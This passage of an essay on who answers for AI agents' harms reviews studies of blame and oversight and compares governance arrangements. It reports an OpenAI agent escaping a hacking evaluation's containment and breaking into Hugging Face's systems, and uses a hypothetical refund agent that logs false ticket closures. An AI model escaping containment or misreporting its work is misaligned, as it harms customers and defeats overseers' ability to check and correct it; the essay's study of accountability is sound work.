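At least three groups at Air Canada could have been responsible for the wrong answer: whoever ran the chatbot, whoever maintained the bereavement policy, and the customer service staff who knew about the mismatch by February 2023. The tribunal didn't have to choose among them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay Moffatt but did not order it to correct the chatbot, so the decision dealt with only one of the six duties, answering for the harm. Some statutes require certain deployers to assign a person to oversee a system, but an ordinary claim for damages does not. A court would not necessarily agree with the executives who, in surveys, named the chief information officer as the one liable.

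A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to appoint somebody to prevent it, but the incentive may be weak. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first application to the decision. If the refund agent had kept making 60 false entries a week for that long, about 3,900 customers would have missed refunds totaling roughly $195,000. Few would sue over $50, especially when Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were C$125, although a winner normally gets the fees back. The retailer would meanwhile have kept the customers' money, so its accounts would show no loss to investigate.

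Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory makes a more general argument in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). It starts from the premise that human operators have careers and professional standing to lose, which affects what they do before anything goes wrong. An AI agent has neither, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, this gives it no personal reason to be careful beforehand. Liability affects the agent only through the choices that people in the organization make about it.

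When an autopilot or a medical device causes harm, society holds the manufacturer and the operator responsible rather than the device, and that seems to work. DeBardeleben largely accepts this comparison for AI agents, but adds that the organization has to turn its liability into controls before the agent acts. Otherwise liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". Somebody has to build those controls, and BSI, the British standards body, notes limited evidence that organizations consistently have clear owners for AI.

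### When the agent is on the organization chart

Some companies now give agents names, job titles and places on the organization chart. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes one firm where, when something goes wrong, people ask why an agent called Kevin made the mistake.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this way of talking changes how managers behave. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other researchers work for the research institute of the consultancy BCG. The team surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% reported that their company listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the surveyed managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analyzed the 813 who passed an attention check.

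Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budget reports, and human resources managers got job descriptions. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they were told about who had drafted them. One group read that they themselves had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. The other two groups read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

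The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and runs from 0 to 1. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but poor precision, so the score would still be low.

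After the review, managers could ask for a second reviewer. Nearly all of them did when no reward tickets were at stake, so the researchers also offered a version in which managers who asked gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organization's leaders and anyone else.

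The table shows how the "AI employee" label changed the results compared with the "AI tool" label.

| Outcome | All managers | Agents not on the chart | Agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069, from 0.44 |
| Asked for a second review, with stakes | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points, from 50% |
| Accountability on the manager | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points, from 51 |
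| Accountability on the AI system | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points, from 19 |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, the F1 score fell by 16% and requests for a second review rose by 44%. These managers still gave themselves the largest share of accountability, about 42 points, and gave the AI system about 27.

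### How far to trust the subgroup result

Wiles and colleagues don't give the size of this subgroup in the experiment. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, as in the survey, it had about 187 people split across three labels. Only 713 managers submitted scorable reviews, so the 16% drop in error checking is based mainly on a comparison of perhaps 110 people.

The statistical evidence for a gap between the two kinds of company also varies by outcome. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than 1% of the time for requests for review, less than 5% of the time for error checking, and between 5% and 10% of the time for the shift in accountability. Most researchers would call the accountability result suggestive at best.

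It is unclear whether the researchers planned to compare these two groups. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the three labels but doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. The team balanced its random groups by field, how often managers review work and how much they use AI, but not by whether their company lists agents on a chart. Still, the idea was evidently not an afterthought, because the team asked about the charts before the experiment and the story about ALEX-3 mentions one.

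The timing of the decision matters because a researcher who tries enough subgroups will eventually find an effect. The draft divides the managers in four ways, by organization chart, daily AI use, technology industry and company size. If the label had no effect and the four divisions were independent, there would be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one "significant" difference on a given outcome at the 5% level. Wiles and colleagues legitimately use the last three as checks on the first, and conclude that none of them reproduces the pattern. That is true of error checking and requests for review, but at companies with 1,000 employees or fewer the label also moved about 6 points of accountability from the manager to the AI system, so this shift may not depend on the chart.

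The stories differed in length of experience as well as label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some people might check a new tool more closely than one they had used for half a year, regardless of its label. This wouldn't easily explain why only one subgroup reacted, but a cleaner test would have kept the length of experience the same.

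The increase in requests for a second review can also be interpreted more kindly than it usually is, because managers under the "AI employee" label checked less well and seem to have been fairly realistic about it. Wiles told HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers were "kicking it down the road", but in this subgroup managers in the tool group caught only 37% of the errors on average, and anyone who caught less than half earned tickets by asking for help. By the researchers' own scoring, the label made managers in this subgroup about 17 points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask. Weaker checking followed by a request for review might do little harm beyond the extra cost if the company has a good second reviewer, but it could do a lot if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else has checked.

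### How the null result disappeared

Popular accounts of the study often left out the finding that applied to most managers. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, they found 18% fewer errors when the AI was treated as an employee. It mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the same figure and also omits both.

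The 18% is probably the relative drop in recall, the share of errors caught. In the March draft, recall fell by about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of 19%, and a later version of the paper may have revised that figure slightly. The bigger problem is that readers would take the result to apply to managers in general. For the roughly three-quarters of managers whose companies don't list agents on an org chart, the best estimate is that the label makes almost no difference to how well they check.

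Krass and HCAMag did not make this mistake. Krass reports that the overall differences were too small to be significant and gives the correct figure of 813 responses. HCAMag reports that the job title "barely" changed anything for most managers.

### When people blame the human more

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. In four studies, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another human. Participants learned that an internal investigation had traced the mistake to the team, but got no hint about which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility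 for the first member.

In the table, *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Mistake | Human's share with an AI teammate | With a human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
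| 2 | 602 in both rows | Another employee's | Falsified client finances | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Another employee's | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both rows | Another employee's | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, the human got 7 to 13 points more of the blame when working with an AI system. The seriousness of the mistake made little difference. Participants also took more of the blame themselves, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

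Nyilasy and colleagues think people take more blame beside an AI system because of perceived autonomy. People see the system as working within limits that others have set, so they assume the human was the one free to question or overrule a decision. In the second study, participants rated the human as more autonomous beside an AI system, and this rating statistically accounted for less than half of the extra blame (about 5 of 12 points). Such an analysis can't prove that the belief about autonomy caused the blame. Two other explanations had less support, namely that participants took more blame because AI threatened their sense of worth or because they thought the AI system lacked a mind.

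The researchers didn't preregister any of the studies, but the effect appeared four times, which makes a fluke unlikely. A more serious limit is that participants faced no consequences for accepting blame. A loan officer who might lose a job over the same mistake could be much less willing to take the blame. All the stories were about bank loans, and none told participants how much control the human had.

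People put more blame on the human, but they still assigned the AI system between 35% and 52% of the responsibility. Most people split responsibility nearly evenly between two humans, but they disagreed more about who was at fault when one teammate was an AI system. For a company, this disagreement may matter as much as the average, since two colleagues judging the same incident could blame different parties and each think the answer obvious.

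### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly address different questions. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare two descriptions of the same AI system, as a tool and as an employee, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI teammate with a human one. A manager could feel less responsible for ALEX-3's work than for a spreadsheet's output, but more responsible for it than for a human colleague's work.

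The Wiles experiment allows a more direct check because it also had a group that read about a human employee. Across all managers, those who read about an AI employee assigned themselves about 2 points more accountability than those who read about a human one. This difference is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues found, but it is much smaller than the 7 to 10 points in their studies of people's own responsibility and could easily be due to chance. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, those who read about an AI employee assigned themselves less accountability, by about 6 points in one set of the paper's estimates and about 15 in another. That goes against Nyilasy and colleagues' result, but it comes from the same small subgroup, where the evidence for a shift in accountability is weak.

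Differences between the settings could explain the rest. The managers were supervising a subordinate, had several parties to share accountability with, and knew of no harm. The online participants imagined working beside an equal, had only two parties to choose from, and had just read that the team was at fault.

This difference in timing suggests that both effects could occur in the same case. Suppose the retailer puts its refund agent on the chart as "Robin" and asks a call center supervisor to approve Robin's weekly report. While nothing seems wrong, the supervisor may think of the report as Robin's work and check it lightly. Once the false entries are discovered, everyone else may conclude that only the supervisor could have objected. The supervisor would then feel less responsible while checking could still help, and get more of the blame afterward.

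No study has followed the same people from approving an agent's work to judging who was responsible after it caused harm. A researcher could do this by having managers approve an agent's work under different labels, revealing a harmful error a week later, and asking the managers and their colleagues who was responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person nearest to the failure protects the system and the organizations behind it.

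Elish's examples come from older kinds of automation. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over just when the speed readings had become unreliable.

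In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, having apparently been watching a show on a phone, but engineers and managers at Uber had designed the system and decided to rely on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

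The studies by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that a crumple zone might form when observers assume the human in a team was free to intervene. They then blame that person even when the design of the work left little time or information to do so. The studies don't show that the extra blame was unfair, because the stories didn't specify how much control the human had. Nyilasy and colleagues say the effect could usefully prevent cases in which nobody feels responsible, but they also warn of scapegoating and of companies learning the wrong lesson from a failure.

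Meta and Amazon both pointed to engineers who had used an agent when explaining what happened. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove that holding the engineers responsible was unfair. In Amazon's case, the fairness depends partly on whether the agent asked the engineer for approval first, which remains unclear. Whoever had set the engineer's broad permissions was further from the event and so less likely to attract attention.

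People sometimes make the opposite mistake and blame the machine. O'Donnell cites a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran, which many people blamed on Claude although the signs pointed to a series of human errors. DeBardeleben makes a similar point about an OpenAI agent that escaped from a hacking evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. DeBardeleben still objects to saying the model "went rogue", because people at OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

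Blaming either the nearest human or the machine draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's target, its permissions and how much its work would be checked. In the refund case, disciplining the supervisor or writing a memo about Robin's mistake would leave the closure target in place.

A well-meaning company can create a crumple zone by naming the supervisor as the agent's owner without providing access to payment records, a way to switch it off, or a say over the target. The supervisor can then be blamed for harm that nobody in that role could have prevented. Two-thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's survey said they answered for systems they didn't fully control, so many senior people may already be in a milder version of this position.

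## Ways of assigning an owner and the evidence for them

Naming the call center supervisor as the refund agent's owner wouldn't help unless the title came with some power. An organization can give that power to a named owner for each system, a chief AI officer, a committee, the business unit that uses the agent, or a team that handles AI incidents. Some organizations, including the US federal government, use several of these at once.

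### A named owner for every system

Australia's federal government has adopted this arrangement. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025, and applies to most federal departments and agencies. The policy requires every AI use it covers to have an "accountable use case owner". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* describes the owner's job.

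The owner enters the system in the agency's register, assesses its likely impact, monitors it regularly and updates the assessment when required. The register lists what the system does, its risk rating, whether it is in use, and the owner's name and email address. Agencies send their registers to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. If the retailer kept such a register and let its staff read it, the supervisor who noticed the false entries could find out within minutes whom to tell.

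This owner has a clear duty to monitor the system and should keep records that would help explain a failure. But the standard doesn't expressly give the owner the power to stop the system or the money to repair it. It recommends "authority and influence" for the senior officials who implement the policy across each agency, but mainly requires skills and knowledge from the owners of individual systems.

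The standard also recommends that agencies consider splitting the owner's role, for example between business and technology staff. The Digital Transformation Agency has a similar split for its own systems, where a system owner and an executive sponsor are jointly responsible for using AI safely. A split makes sense because one person may know what the system is for and the other how it works. But responsibility charts usually allow only one accountable person per task. If the retailer split ownership between the product manager and an engineer, they would still argue over who caused the false entries, unless the register recorded which of them had to act first.

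### A chief AI officer

The US government created chief AI officers under President Biden, and at least 57 federal agencies had one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the position. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 3, 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. The memo requires every agency to have a chief AI officer with enough authority to do the job.

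The chief AI officer keeps a list of the agency's AI uses and sets up the process for deciding which are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before launch, monitor them afterwards and let people appeal harmful decisions where appropriate. The officer can waive these requirements for a particular system but can't delegate that decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

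If a high-impact system breaks the rules and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using it, but the memo doesn't specify who does this. A chief AI officer can apply pressure by revoking a waiver or reclassifying a system as high-impact, but somebody else would probably have to switch it off. The memo also leaves explaining and repairing a failure to others.

The chief AI officer has to promote AI as well as oversee it. According to MeriTalk, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and contrasts that role with "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An officer whose main achievement is getting the agency to use more AI may be slow to recommend stopping a popular system. Agencies can also give the job to their chief information officer, who may have bought the system.

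How an agency classifies a system also matters, because high-impact AI needs extra risk management. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants likely doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be correct if a person really makes the decision. But a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the 20 that the AI ranks highest, so the AI has in effect rejected the other 480.

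At the retailer, a chief AI officer would know that the refund agent existed but probably wouldn't notice the false entries. The officer could help more beforehand, by requiring every team whose agent closes tickets to check a sample of them against what actually happened.

### A cross-department committee

In the IAPP's spring 2024 survey, Sentinella and colleagues found that 39% of respondents' organizations had an AI governance committee, counting committees that also discussed other topics. The largest US agencies must have one. The agency's deputy head chairs the committee, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and members include IT, security, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights staff.

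Mastercard, one of the companies Sentinella and colleagues profile, has a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists that screens proposed AI projects. The team sends potentially high-risk projects to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair. The team and the council then advise departments on what to change.

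A committee like this is well suited to approving systems because its members would each notice different problems. It can also help explain a failure that involves several departments. But it can't watch an agent between meetings, and it would be slow to stop one. If the supervisor reported the false entries just after a monthly meeting, the agent could make about 260 more before the committee met again.

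Sitting on a committee may not by itself change how people work. The University of Notre Dame's *Raise the Bar 2025* (2025) reports that several speakers described new cross-department groups, but panelists thought that incentives and culture had not caught up. The retailer's product manager, for example, could sit on the committee and still earn a bonus for closing tickets. Some companies are experimenting with adding responsible AI to their leaders' performance goals, which would address the incentive problem more directly.

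### Business ownership with a separate check

The federal memo also uses a version of the three lines. Agencies must let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI system, and OMB encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the system's intended result. For a high-impact system, a reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop it first examines the impact assessment. The official then receives the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk.

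IBM similarly places compliance specialists in its business units, where they help manage assessments and controls for new AI systems. A central office sets the overall requirements.

In principle, the business unit can take on nearly all six duties. The retailer's head of customer service could approve the agent, have staff watch it, order a shutdown, pay customers back and answer their complaints. Engineers would still have to explain the failure and change the software.

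But the unit may benefit from the misbehavior, as customer service does when false entries raise its closure rate, so the separate check has to continue after launch. Federal agencies must test high-impact systems and have people review them periodically where feasible, using monitoring designed to detect unforeseen circumstances.

For the refund agent, risk staff could do this check in less than two hours a week by comparing 50 randomly chosen closed tickets with the payment records, at two minutes a ticket. About 6% of closed tickets are false, so the chance of finding at least one false entry in the sample would be 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%.

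### A team for AI incidents

A dedicated incident team would work like a security response team, except that it would also handle cases with no attacker. Staff and customers would report problems to it, and it would already have permission to cut off an agent's access, preserve records and call in engineers. It would close a case only after someone had found the cause or accepted responsibility for the remaining risk.

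Public examples of separate teams for AI incidents are hard to find. Australia's policy requires agencies to have a way of managing AI incidents, and the Digital Transformation Agency has adapted a draft OECD definition of the term, but an agency could comply without creating a separate team. At OpenAI, which supplies AI models, the safety and security teams do part of the work of such a team by sorting reports to its bug bounties.

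US agencies have to provide a narrower reporting channel. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them until March 11, 2026, to set up a process for staff to report language model outputs that violate the administration's principles on unbiased AI. Staff can report an output even if there was no attacker or data breach, but many kinds of misbehavior would fall outside those principles.

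An incident team is best at stopping misbehavior and explaining it, which the other arrangements do worst. If the supervisor reported the refund agent, the team could act that day to block it from closing tickets. The team would then have a reason to check exchanges and warranty claims too. But it would have had no part in approving the agent, and it would learn about the false entries only if someone reported them.

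The team also needs practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails* recommends regular drills in detecting a failure, rolling back a system and disclosing what happened. A small company would struggle to keep a whole team on standby for AI incidents, but it could train one on-call engineer and a deputy.

### The duties side by side

The first two rows of the table follow the Australian and US documents. The others are inferences from how the arrangements normally work.

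| Arrangement | Approve | Watch | Stop | Explain | Repair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner (Australia) | Assesses the impact | Yes | Not specified | Keeps records | Not specified | Inside the agency |
| Chief AI officer (US) | Pilots and waivers | Sets up the process | Indirectly | Not specified | Not specified | To OMB |
| Committee | Yes | No | Slowly | Helps | Advises | Rarely |
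| Business unit with a separate check | Yes | Yes | Yes | With engineers | With engineers | Yes |
| Incident team | No | After a report | Yes | Yes | With engineers | Helps |

The business unit covers the most duties but is also the most likely to have a stake in the agent's score. An incident team would fill the most serious gaps in the other arrangements. It works best alongside a named owner who checks the agent's work, because the team can't investigate an agent that nobody reports.

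### What the evidence measures

The IAPP's survey is the main attempt to connect these structures with results, but it measures results by respondents' opinions. Sentinella and colleagues looked at whether organizations with committees reported fewer difficulties. Of respondents whose organizations were working on AI governance, 49% had a committee. The share was lower among those who said that AI governance lacked a clear mandate (41%), that the board didn't understand AI (40%) or its governance (37%), that expectations for AI were unclear (43%), or that there was too little representation at senior levels (39%).

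These links are unsurprising, because a committee of senior leaders is itself a form of senior representation, and a board that already understands AI may be more likely to set one up. Committees had no significant link with the other 11 difficulties compared, such as shortages of staff and money. One of those 11, not having fully established the management of AI risk, is probably the most closely related to harm.

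In the same survey, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act. The figure was 67% where the privacy department led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. Sentinella and colleagues conclude that privacy and ethics departments are better candidates than IT to lead AI governance.

The survey is too weak to support that conclusion. Many respondents in the privacy-led group were probably rating their own department. Only about 30 organizations had ethics and compliance in charge, so the 74% has a margin of error of around 16 points even if the sample was random. The Act had not yet come into force when people answered, so nobody could check their confidence against experience. IT staff may also have been more realistic about how hard compliance would be.

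The evidence on seniority has a similar problem. Confidence was 71% where the most senior person working on AI governance was a senior vice president, compared with 52% where that person was in the C-suite. This gap isn't a good reason to give the job to someone less senior, because small companies often assign it to a top executive when they have nobody else, and they differ from large companies in many other ways.

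IBM counted incidents, but its figures don't separate clear ownership from other controls. The experiment that Kropp and colleagues describe changed what managers called the agent, not who owned it. Neither result shows that any of the five arrangements reduces harm.

A large company could run a better test. Suppose it has 200 agents and plans to give each a named owner over the next year. It could choose at random which 100 get owners first, then plant the same harmless fault in all 200 and record how many of the faults are reported and how long each takes to stop. If staff stopped the fault within a day in 80 of the agents with owners and 50 of those without, that would be much stronger evidence than anyone's confidence that owners help. Public agencies could also help by publishing their incidents. OMB already makes most of them publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers,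 but it doesn't require counts of incidents.

### Scapegoats, delays and too many agents

Critics of named ownership worry that it gives a company someone to blame. An article on AIhub argues that an agent's actions emerge from its training data, design and inputs in ways that no individual fully controls. If so, holding one person accountable for them seems unfair, and a powerless owner could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

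This is a good argument against blaming the owner for everything the agent does, but a weaker one against having an owner, because an owner can switch the agent off without controlling the model's training. The company can judge owners on how they used the powers they had. An owner who checked a sample of tickets every week and stopped the agent after finding a false entry did the job well, even though customers had already lost money. A company that can't give the owner those powers should name somebody more senior as owner.

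Some people complain that committees delay useful work. One way to reduce delays is to screen projects, as Mastercard does, so that its council sees only the potentially high-risk ones. Randstad, a recruitment company, leaves daily work to a small group and has separate bodies for strategy and ethics, partly so that each can decide quickly. The federal memo exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

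Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) suggest in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* that good governance may speed up innovation. Their summary includes no measurement of this, and its publisher, the IAPP, represents people who do governance work. Staff could plausibly work faster when they know the rules, but a new approval step will usually delay at least some projects.

The delay matters most once an agent is running. The company could let one person halt the agent immediately but leave the committee to decide whether to turn it back on, because a mistaken halt might slow the retailer's refunds for an afternoon, while a mistaken restart could bring back the false entries for weeks.

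A single executive can't watch hundreds of agents. *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the problem reminds the Wharton professor Eric Bradlow of the factory worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who struggles to keep up with an accelerating assembly line. If each of 200 agents needed the same weekly check as the refund agent, the checks would take about 333 hours a week, which is more than eight full-time employees could work.

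But a chief AI officer can leave the checking to the agents' owners. Forty owners with five agents each would spend a little over eight hours a week on it, and less if software compared the records automatically. The officer could then concentrate on making sure that every agent has an owner and that the owners do their checks. The checking costs money, and a company that won't pay for it may have to run fewer agents.

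### What a named owner needs

The owner needs authority to stop the agent without permission from anyone whose target depends on it. A deputy should hold that authority at night and on holidays. The company can test this by asking the owner to stop the agent during a quiet hour and timing how long it takes. If the owner has to call an engineer who may be unreachable, the owner can't reliably stop the agent.

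Access to logs has to include records the agent didn't write, such as the retailer's payment records. If those records contain personal data, privacy staff should agree to the access before launch, because negotiating it during an incident would waste time.

The budget has to cover staff time for checking, engineers' time for repairs and compensation for the people harmed. After three weeks, the retailer would owe its customers about $9,000 in missing refunds. An owner who needed finance to approve each payment might be tempted to call the problem a minor bug. Many organizations seem short of money for this work. In the IAPP's survey, 64% of respondents considered their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% sufficient.

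A defined scope states which agent a person owns, for which tasks and with which permissions. Scope is harder to define when one system does many jobs. Australia's policy lets an agency treat such a system as a single use, with controls to match its riskiest task, or give each use a separate owner. Having one owner is simpler, but that person may not understand all the tasks. If there are several owners, the agency needs a rule for who can halt the whole system when they disagree.

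The scope also has to change with the agent. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities, which may not trigger a full review. If the retailer wants its refund agent to approve warranty claims, the head of customer service should have to accept or refuse that extra responsibility before the agent starts.
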